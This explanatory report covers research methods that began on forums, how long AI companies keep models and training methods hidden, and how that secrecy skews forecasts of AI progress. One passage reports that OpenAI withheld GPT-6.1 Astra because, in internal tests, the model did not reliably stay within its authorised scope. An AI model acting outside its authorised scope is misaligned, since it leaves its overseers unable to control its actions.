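*YaRN* appeared at the end of August 2023, about two months after the post. It credits bloc97, kaiokendev and a third developer, emozilla, by their online names. It builds on an improved version of the method, which leaves fast pairs at their original speed, slows the slowest pairs by the full factor, and applies a mixture of the two to those in between. The paper also compared the competing methods under the same conditions, which the forum posts had not done systematically.

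These comparisons mattered because the original post was only partly right. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the results for bloc97's first method as mixed. The method beat simple scaling of positions when the model had no further training, but it lost that advantage when developers trained the model on longer texts. Someone who read only the Reddit post could have chosen the wrong method for a model they planned to train.

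### How a blog post changed the way companies train models

Muon is an optimiser, the part of the training software that updates a model's weights. Keller Jordan and several other developers announced it in a blog post in 2024. By then they had used it to set records in "speedruns", competitions to train a small model to a fixed score as quickly as possible.

After each batch of examples, the software calculates a gradient, which says how a small change in each weight would affect the model's mistakes. Most optimisers smooth out these gradients by keeping a running total, called the momentum:

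Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Here G is the latest gradient and μ, a number below 1, controls how quickly old gradients fade. For a layer whose weights form a matrix, M is a matrix as well. Any matrix can be written as

M = USVᵀ

where U and V contain a set of directions and S contains the strength of each. A few directions are often much stronger than the rest, so they dominate the change to the weights. Muon removes the strengths and uses approximately UVᵀ instead, which gives every direction about the same influence. This is what it means to orthogonalise the momentum.

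Calculating U and V exactly would take too long at every step. Muon therefore divides M by its overall size to get a starting matrix X, and then applies this formula five times:

X → 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

The formula keeps the matrix's directions and changes only their strengths. Suppose a matrix has two directions, with strengths 3 and 0.3. Dividing the matrix by its overall size changes the strengths to about 0.995 and 0.100. After five rounds of the formula, they are about 0.70 and 0.71, so the direction that was ten times weaker now contributes about as much as the other. The strengths don't need to reach exactly 1, because a separate setting controls the size of the whole change.

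The speedruns provided public evidence that this worked. *Muon opimizer* [sic], a download page for the code, reports that the method cut the record time for matching a small version of GPT-2 by about 26% (a 1.35x speedup). The method also cut the record for a standard image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one chip. Rivals who doubted these numbers could run the code, and anyone with a better optimiser had an incentive to prove it by taking the record.

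But these were small models, and many training tricks stop helping at a larger scale. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, tested Muon on much larger ones and confirmed the blog post's findings in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, published in February 2025. The paper also made Muon easier for other companies to adopt, because its way of adjusting the size of each change lets engineers reuse settings they have already tuned for AdamW, an older and very common optimiser. PyTorch now includes Muon and offers Moonshot's adjustment alongside Jordan's original.

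### Did game players discover step-by-step prompting?

The history of step-by-step prompting is less certain. An early language model might have given the wrong answer if asked directly how many pens are left after someone removes nine pens from 17 boxes of 12. It was more likely to be right if it first wrote out 17 × 12 = 204 and then 204 − 9 = 195. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and writing out the steps lets it use earlier results in later ones.

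In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's GPT-3, reportedly found that a character in the game could solve a maths problem if they got it to explain its working. Google researchers made a similar method famous in January 2022 with a paper on "chain-of-thought prompting".

The players' claim rests on old forum posts and recollections, which are weaker evidence than the dated posts and code in the other two cases. It is also unclear how much they discovered. Getting one character to solve a few sums shows that the trick can work, but the players may have seen its wider importance or just found it funny. The Google team tested the method on several sets of problems with models of different sizes and found that it helped large models much more than small ones. Players with access to a single game could not easily have learned this.

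### What three successes can prove

These cases show that useful methods can start outside papers, but not how often they do, because people remember the successes. Suppose a forum contains 10,000 suggestions for improving language models and three become famous. We couldn't tell from those three whether the other 9,997 were all useless or whether 300 of them worked just as well but attracted no attention.

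The three methods are also unusual because each ended up in a paper. The papers appeared after about two months for RoPE scaling and Muon, and after perhaps a year and a half for step-by-step prompting. These cases are good evidence that papers can arrive late, but we can learn little from them about methods that never reach the literature. A better example of lasting unpublished work would be a method that works well in one popular program and never interests a researcher, but such a method would be much harder to find.

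The developers also drew on the literature. Researchers had introduced RoPE in a paper, bloc97 had read Meta's preprint and used published theory about neural networks, and Muon relies on a known way of approximating matrices. Dividing credit for the resulting improvement between the posts and the papers would be hard.

Informal publication was clearly faster in these cases, and it let people who had no reason to write a paper contribute. It also let users try methods the same day. It works best when a test takes few resources and has an obvious result, as in a speedrun, and less well for claims about safety or very large models, which few forum readers have the resources to check.

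To better estimate how much useful work stays informal, researchers could take a random sample of posts, try each method, compare it with the best published alternative, and then search for a later paper that described it. The hidden-gems study comes closest because it included some models at random. But it tested finished models, and a good score doesn't show whether the developer had a new idea or just trained an old model on better examples.

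## How far ahead are company models, and how long do their methods stay secret?

Companies can hide how good their newest models are and how they made them, and these two secrets can last for very different lengths of time. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public about seven months after training it, but more than three years later it still hasn't published the training method. A company could also do the opposite, building a model entirely from published ideas and never letting an outsider try it.

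Companies' lead can mean either the gap between the best internal model and the best model the public can use, or the time between when a method is discovered and when the rest of the field learns about it.

### Five dates in the life of a model

Both gaps depend on when certain things happened to a model:

- **Training ends**, and the company has a working model.
- **Internal use begins**, when staff start using the model in their own work.
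- **Restricted access begins**, when selected outsiders can use it.
- **General release** opens it to anyone, or to anyone who pays.
- **The method becomes known**, in enough detail for others to repeat it.

The release lag is the time between a capability first existing inside the company and its general release. Outsiders rarely know when the capability first existed, so they usually have to count from the first public sign of the model, which gives only a minimum.

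Internal use matters because a company can use an unreleased model to develop its next models, while outsiders can neither test it nor see what it contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the internal deployment of the two models it covers. OpenAI published the card on 17 November 2026, the day it released them, too late for outsiders to learn from the section about a model that was still unreleased.

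The table gives the known dates for five models.

| Model | Training ended | Internal use | Restricted access | General release | Method known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Unknown | From August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Not in full |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unknown | Testers by March 2026, selected organisations by the end of April | Not by the end of April 2026 | No |
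| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | In testing by late September 2026 | None known | Planned for October 2026, then withheld | No |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | By September 2026 | None known | Not by 24 November 2026 | No |

The GPT-4 dates come mostly from the system card that OpenAI published with the model. Outside experts began testing GPT-4 in August 2022, the month its training ended. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was running on it by February 2023, but Microsoft confirmed this only when OpenAI released the model, so some people used GPT-4 for weeks without knowing. The August date is a little misleading, because OpenAI spent the following months adapting the model, and the version customers got didn't exist until later.

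The earliest firm date for Mythos Preview is March 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated an early version that month, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic must have had the model before then, but it isn't clear for how long.

OpenAI staff were working with GPT-6 Astra by 7 August 2026, when the company paused internal work with the model that didn't meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The rollout began 27 days later, on 3 September. The real lag was longer, since a company has usually finished building a model before it raises concerns about it publicly.

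OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. At the end of September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said it was delaying the release to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It released two other models of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to its list of releases. When OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers on 17 November, GPT-6.1 Astra had existed for at least 50 days.

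In the last case, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 without releasing the model that wrote them, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was also based on this model's work. Mathematicians can check the proofs, and OpenAI warned that those without a computer-checked version could contain errors. But nobody outside OpenAI can find out how many problems the model failed to solve, or how well it does on other tasks. It was still unreleased on 24 November, so its lag was at least eight weeks.

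These cases probably aren't typical. We know about them only because a company, a leak or a journalist revealed that the model existed, so the table leaves out any model that stayed completely secret.

### What could a three-month lag hide?

To say how much better a hidden model is, we need a scale. Single benchmarks work badly over several years because early models get almost everything wrong on a hard test and later models get almost everything right on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI runs, combines many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that a model's result depends on its ability, C, and on the benchmark's difficulty, D:

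expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α controls how quickly results improve with ability on that benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together. It can put an old test and a new one on the same scale because some models took both. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 at 150.

If a benchmark's α is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model whose ability is 3.75 points higher scores 59%, and one whose ability is 8 points higher scores 69%.

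In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI puts recent progress at about 15 points a year. If a company releases each model three months after it exists, and internal models improve at the same rate as public ones, the hidden lead is

15 × 3/12 = 3.75 points

This is only an illustration, because the three-month lag is an assumption. Known lags vary from a minimum of 27 days for GPT-6 Astra to about seven months for GPT-4. Progress is also uneven, so the same delay can hide much more in one period than in another. In Epoch AI's table of scores, GPT-5.4 is only 0.24 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released 28 days earlier. GPT-5.5 came 49 days after GPT-5.4 and scored 2.09 points higher.

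The scores are also too uncertain to measure a difference of 3.75 points. GPT-5.5 has a score of 158.2, with a range of 155.4 to 165.8. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike and would cancel out in a comparison, but comparing a hidden model requires a score for it. Epoch AI's table includes one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, and leaves its score blank. OpenAI is better placed to make the comparison because it has its own version of the index, the OECI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, discusses the OECI.

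OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Few models have exact dates for both. Its ECI score is 147.3, about five points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in between. That gap is close to the 4.8 points that the rule of 15 points a year would predict for 117 days. But the match means less than it seems to, because ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark and had tested the December version, said OpenAI had confirmed that the April version was a different model.

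### A company's figures for its own hidden models

In November 2026 OpenAI gave outsiders an unusual look at its internal progress by publishing measurements of how well its base models predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but thought the industry urgently needed shared safety standards.

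The measure is log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 40%, L would be about 0.92. At 47%, it would be about 0.76. (This assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in the field.)

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. After giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, OpenAI upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. Answers to long-standing questions then began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. That model may be the one behind the 722 manuscripts.

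The figures also show that five days after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI already had a stronger base model internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model.

It is hard to say what that gap means for users. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar log-perplexities, but their ECI scores are 126.0 and 153.7. Nearly all of that improvement came from post-training and reasoning, which log-perplexity leaves out. Log-perplexities are also hard to compare between companies because developers use different test data, as Pachocki admits in the list of drawbacks in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models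 on only a small amount of held-out data.

We can conclude that OpenAI's internal work was ahead of its products in late 2026, and that part of the lead was in pre-training. We can't tell from the graph whether the lead was two months or ten.

### How the method behind reasoning models became public

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Their history shows how hard it is to tell when a method stopped being secret.

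The first ingredient was a base model that could use such working productively. According to Free Press Journal's account of Pachocki's essay, GPT-4 could do this, and that led to modern reasoning models. OpenAI therefore had such a model by August 2022. Its interest in the subject was public by May 2023, when it published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step in a solution.

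In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported on another reasoning project, code-named Strawberry. Readers could learn from these articles that OpenAI was working on reasoning, but not how its methods worked.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results improved both with more training and with more time spent reasoning before answering. It did not publish the details of its training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

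DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offered a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 with a detailed paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. The main idea is simple enough to explain here. The model tries the same problem several times, and a program checks each answer and gives it a reward, r. The training then compares each attempt with the others:

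advantage of an attempt = (r − average r) ÷ standard deviation of r

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. The software makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Nobody has to write out a worked solution or score the individual steps.

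DeepSeek first trained an experimental version this way without showing it any worked examples. Its score on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, though companies seldom publish their failures. But DeepSeek didn't release its training data or the full training code, so Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to reconstruct the missing parts.

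The method behind o1 stayed secret for about four months if we count from o1-preview, 14 months from the Q* report, or up to 29 months from the end of GPT-4's training. Fourteen months seems the most reasonable estimate, but Q* may not have used the same method as o1.

The end date is uncertain too, because OpenAI has never published its own recipe. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The R1 paper therefore disclosed a working method that resembles OpenAI's in some ways, but outsiders still can't tell how closely. DeepSeek had also published the comparison formula above in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, but rivals lacked evidence that this sort of training could achieve so much with a strong base model.

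### How rivals learn what a company won't publish

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses several ways knowledge moves between companies, including researchers changing jobs and gossiping. Researchers probably carry the most useful knowledge, since someone who has worked on a project knows what failed as well as what worked. They move in both directions between the richest companies and smaller ones.

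Leaks are less predictable. The leaked source code of Claude Code let rivals study the harness but not how Anthropic had trained the model, and the Mythos leak revealed only that a model existed.

Rivals can also learn about a company's methods by examining its product. Anyone who paid for o1-preview could see that it took longer over hard problems, and OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning tokens. An engineer could infer from this that the model was writing out long reasoning before each answer. Such clues, combined with public papers, can be enough to work out a method. Epoch AI mentions a small team of academics who nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited information.

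Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that an idea works. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that other athletes soon broke once one runner had. Suppose a company could spend $20 million on an idea that would be worth $100 million if it worked. If the company thinks the chance of success is 10%, it expects to lose $10 million and won't try. If a rival then releases a product that uses the idea, the chance might rise to 80%, for an expected gain of $60 million. The company would then have good reason to pay for the experiments, though it would still have to work out the details.

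Keeping the recipe secret doesn't prevent this effect, because the product itself is the evidence. A company can prevent it only by hiding the model, so a longer release lag also tends to keep the method secret for longer.

Another route is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek did this openly with its R1 model, using R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on hard science questions, compared with 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on the AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%.

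DeepSeek trained these small models on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Another company could have done the same with R1's outputs and gotten a good reasoning model without learning how to train one from scratch. To surpass R1, it would probably still need to develop its own reinforcement learning.

Distillation doesn't need a huge amount of data. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic had accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of training on Claude's outputs. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025, and DeepSeek later denied copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

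A company can block this route by choosing its customers. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to only a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company had been seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that wanted to distil its models.

### What the open-weight lag measures

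Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

A four-month lag and an 8-point gap seem inconsistent, since at 15 points a year, four months is only 5 points. The two figures probably compare the open model with different closed models. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, while the gap is measured against the best closed model available now, which may have just jumped ahead.

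yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a clear example from a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 51 in June 2026 and matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. By then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind by one measure and 9 points behind by the other.

The lag also depends on the task. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it is six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs. It has varied over time as well. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but that DeepSeek-R1 came only four months after o1-preview.

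Even four months may be too low an estimate of the overall gap. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. This could be because developers tune their models for public tests. The private tests might also exaggerate the gap if the testers ran open models through outside providers that served them badly.

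This lag is different from how long methods stay secret. Suppose a company discovers a method in January and releases a model that uses it in April. An open-weight developer trains on that model's outputs and matches it in August. The open-weight lag is four months, but the developer has taken seven months to match what the company had internally, and nobody outside the company has learned the method.

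A developer may know how to build a better model but not have enough chips to do it. Epoch AI says Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and concludes that copying methods probably can't make up for a tenfold difference. Some of the open-weight lag therefore comes from a shortage of computing and would remain even if every company published everything.

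The four-month gap leaves little time to copy a closed model's method after its release. Epoch AI assumes, as an example, that a new training run takes three months. A developer who waited for the release would then have only one month to work out the method, and a new method usually needs many experiments. Open-weight developers probably save time by distilling, by improving a base model they already have, or by making the same discoveries before the closed model comes out.

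### Is the hidden lead large or small?

People who think the lead is large can point to mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, with help from an unreleased version of Claude. According to Exame, the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Mathlib, its main library, said they had verified the proof. Together with OpenAI's manuscripts, this suggests that two companies had internal models with abilities few people would have expected from the public ones.

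Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their companies' next models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, according to Exame's summary of Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They also worried about the models' safety. These worries could widen the lead, because a company that doesn't trust a model may delay its release but keep using it internally, where it could help to build its successor.

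These people are in a position to know, but they are anonymous and were mainly describing a safety problem, not measuring a lead. Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check many proofs automatically, so a company can let a model make thousands of attempts at a problem and keep the one that works. Some of the apparent lead could come from spending far more on each problem than a customer would pay. A model that is a year ahead in mathematics isn't necessarily a year ahead at writing contracts or fixing software.

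Companies lose money by not selling their best models, and their rivals are close behind. On Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). A company with a model that scored 75 could take many customers from the other two. Companies also release models often, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out just 75 days after GPT-6 Astra first rolled out. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says GPT-5 disappointed people because it seemed like a small step after the many models OpenAI had released since GPT-4.

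The close public scores don't show on their own that internal models are only slightly ahead of public ones. If the three companies had internal models at 75, 72 and 70, and each held back the last 10 points, the public scores would be the same. The case for a small lead therefore depends on the incentive to release first, which is weaker when all the leading companies are worried about safety or when a government wants them to wait.

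Caution can also shrink the lead if it slows training. Exame reports that Anthropic told Axios it had postponed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety, and that OpenAI had paused some internal training. If a company stops training for two months but releases its existing models on schedule, its unreleased models will be less far ahead of its public ones.

The dated cases fit a typical lag of one to several months better than a lag of years. For general ability, a hidden lead of a few ECI points seems more likely than one of 20, which is more than a year's progress at the recent rate. The lead in mathematics could be much larger. It will be easier to judge once the public can use a model that produces comparable proofs at a normal price, because the release date will put an upper limit on how long only the companies had that ability.

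## How does missing work distort forecasts of AI progress?

Many AI forecasts extend a trend in public models. This can work even when companies keep a lot of their work secret. If companies always release their models three months after building them, the public trend is three months out of date but has the right slope. Errors are larger when the delay changes, or when a forecast needs information that companies don't publish, such as how much computing went into a model.

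### What a release lag does to a trend

Let I(t) be the ability of the best internal model at time t, and P(t) the ability of the best public one. If companies release each model after a lag of L, then

P(t) = I(t − L)

If internal ability grows by a steady number of points a year and public ability trails it by a fixed time, both grow at the same rate, and the gap between them equals that rate times the lag. At 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lag puts the public figure 5 points below the internal one. A fixed lag doesn't change the rate of steady percentage growth either. If a quantity doubles every four months, a four-month lag halves the public figure but leaves the doubling time unchanged.

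When the lag itself changes, public ability grows at a different rate:

dP/dt = I′(t − L) × (1 − dL/dt)

Here I′ is the internal growth rate, and dL/dt is how fast the lag is growing. Suppose the lag rises steadily from two months to six over a year. Then dL/dt is 4/12, or 1/3, and true growth of 15 points a year looks like 15 × 2/3 = 10. At the start of the year, the public has what companies had two months earlier, and at the end it has what they had six months earlier, so it sees only eight months of progress in 12.

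In the reverse case, the lag between development and release falls from six months to two over a year. The public sees 16 months of progress in 12, so annual growth of 15 points looks like 20. An outsider could easily mistake the companies' faster releases for faster research.

These errors grow when people extend the trend. A forecaster who saw 10 points of progress last year would predict 20 over the next two years. If the lag then stays at six months, the public will see 30.

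The lag can't keep changing at this rate for long. It can't fall below zero, and if it rose by four months every year, it would soon exceed any lag we have good evidence for. A changing lag therefore distorts short trends the most. If the lag took six years to rise from two months to six, growth of 15 points a year would look like about 14.2, a small error.

Releases also come in jumps, which makes short trends even harder to read. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic appeared to make about half a year's normal progress in the two months before it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The essay asks whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. We can't tell from the release dates, because Anthropic may have been developing Mythos while it finished the previous model. In that case, the time between the two announcements would be a poor measure of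 how long the progress took.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Even with a constant lag, the public learns late that internal progress has sped up. An investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives a rare chance to compare the public trend with the internal one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and could see test scores for unreleased models.

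METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR said its own figure was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal scores are inconsistent with the view that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Someone who looked only at public models could still hold that view.

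The effect on the estimate was small, though. The 1.7 figure is well inside METR's interval, so the hidden models mainly helped show that the acceleration had continued. METR was also less certain than the interval suggests, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that using AI in research caused about 80% of it. An outsider would struggle to reach either conclusion, because separating these causes requires computing data that companies rarely publish.

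Readers can't check METR's reasoning very well either. In the public version of a report of about 100 pages, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

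METR also compared the public and private versions of an August risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). A forecaster who relied on the public version would have underestimated the pace of progress.

### Guessing how much computing a model used

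Forecasters often want to know how much models improve when developers train them with more computing. For closed models, they have to estimate that computing from leaks, spending and the number of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. If the chips averaged 35% of that speed for 95 days, training used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate falls to 1.6 × 10²⁵ at 25% of that speed and rises to 2.9 × 10²⁵ at 45%.

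The leak makes that a fairly good estimate. For one xAI training run, some people suggest 10²⁷ FLOP, while others put it closer to 10²⁶. A tenfold disagreement can ruin a forecast. For example, a forecaster might see that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP scores 140 on some index and a newer one scores 150, and assume that compute explains the whole difference.

- If the newer model used 10²⁶ FLOP, a fivefold increase bought 10 points. Each tenfold increase is then worth about 14.3 points, and a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP should score about 179.
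- If it used 10²⁷ FLOP, the same 10 points took a fiftyfold increase. Each tenfold increase is worth only about 5.9 points, and the 10²⁸ model should score about 156.

The two forecasts differ by about 23 points, or a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year, even though the forecaster knows both models' scores exactly.

An accurate figure for the final training run can also mislead. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much computing for each new generation of GPT, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Transformer describes headlines declaring that scaling was dead. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) instead attributes the drop to OpenAI finding a cheaper way to improve its models. Suppose a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep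 post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Someone who tracked only final training runs would have thought that OpenAI was cutting back. It is also unclear what to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training examples.

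### How fast do methods improve?

Algorithmic progress is the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old model used C₁ FLOP and a new one reaches the same score with C₂ after T years, the annual improvement is

(C₁ ÷ C₂)^(1/T)

If a model matches last year's best with a third of the computing, efficiency has improved threefold. But if the new model could have used anywhere from a tenth of the old model's computing to the same amount, the improvement could be anywhere from tenfold to none. Comparing models further apart in time reduces this uncertainty, because a tenfold error in computing changes the estimated annual rate of improvement by a factor of ten when the models are one year apart, but only by about 1.8 when they are four years apart.

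Published estimates vary widely. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the improvement at a factor of about three per year. In December 2025 it estimated a factor of about six, with a range of one to 50, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60. The table applies each rate to a capability that costs $100 million to train today.

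| Estimate | Annual improvement | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3x | $3.7 million |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6x | $460,000 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025, full range | 1x to 50x | $100 million to $800 |
| MIRI researcher | 16x to 60x | $24,000 to $460 |

It is unreasonable to expect a $100 million capability to cost $460 in three years. The table shows that these estimates are of little use for predicting when a small company or a criminal could afford to copy today's best models.

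Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 work measured how well models predict text, which misses most of the gains from post-training. The MIRI estimate is of how quickly later models match a level another model has already reached, which is usually easier than reaching it first.

Secrecy biases estimates of algorithmic efficiency in both directions. Researchers who rely on models with published computing figures miss companies' best unpublished methods, so their estimates are too low. But a small published model may have learned from a closed model's outputs. Because nobody has counted the closed model's training, the small model looks extremely efficient and the estimate is too high. Companies hold the best data. METR could see Anthropic's historical figures for algorithmic efficiency, but the public can't.

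### Using papers to measure research effort

To forecast whether AI could rapidly improve itself, people need to know how much progress a given amount of research buys. A common way to express this is

r = doublings of efficiency ÷ doublings of research effort

Suppose that over some period efficiency doubles six times while research effort doubles three times, so r is 2. Now suppose AI systems take over the research. When their efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, which eventually leads to two more doublings of efficiency, and progress gets faster and faster. If r is below 1, each round produces less than the one before, and progress slows down. (This leaves out other limits, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.)

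An analyst might use the number of papers to measure research effort, because papers are easy to count. But if companies' unpublished research is growing faster than the literature, effort has grown more than the analyst thinks. Suppose papers doubled three times but true effort doubled eight times. Then r is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, and the forecast no longer predicts an explosion. Missing papers can therefore make forecasts overestimate the speed of progress, although missing models usually cause an underestimate.

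In Akcigit and colleagues' career data, industry's share of AI researchers grew much faster than its share of papers, which suggests that papers undercount industry's effort.

Measuring research effort by spending captures unpublished work. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But spending also rises when salaries or chip prices go up, which can make research look less productive than it is. If companies hide efficiency gains as well as effort, measured progress is too low, which has the same effect.

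### Questions that need a public answer

Forecasting competitions usually rely on public evidence to settle questions, because everyone has to be able to check the answers. Suppose the question is whether an AI system will score 90% on a certain test by the end of 2027. A company's model reaches 90% in October 2027, but the company doesn't announce it until February 2028. The question resolves as "no", and a forecaster who correctly predicted that a system would reach 90% in time loses points to one who didn't.

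Good forecasters will allow for the delay between a company building a model and the public learning of it. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that some company will have such a model by the end of 2027, but only a 45% chance by the end of August that year. If they expect a four-month delay, they should put the chance that the public will know of such a model by the end of 2027 at 45%. It would be a mistake to quote that figure as the chance that the technology will exist by then.

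Unpublished work can mislead forecasters. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by 31 December 2022, but if someone had asked on that date whether anyone had trained such a model, the answer would have looked like a clear "no".

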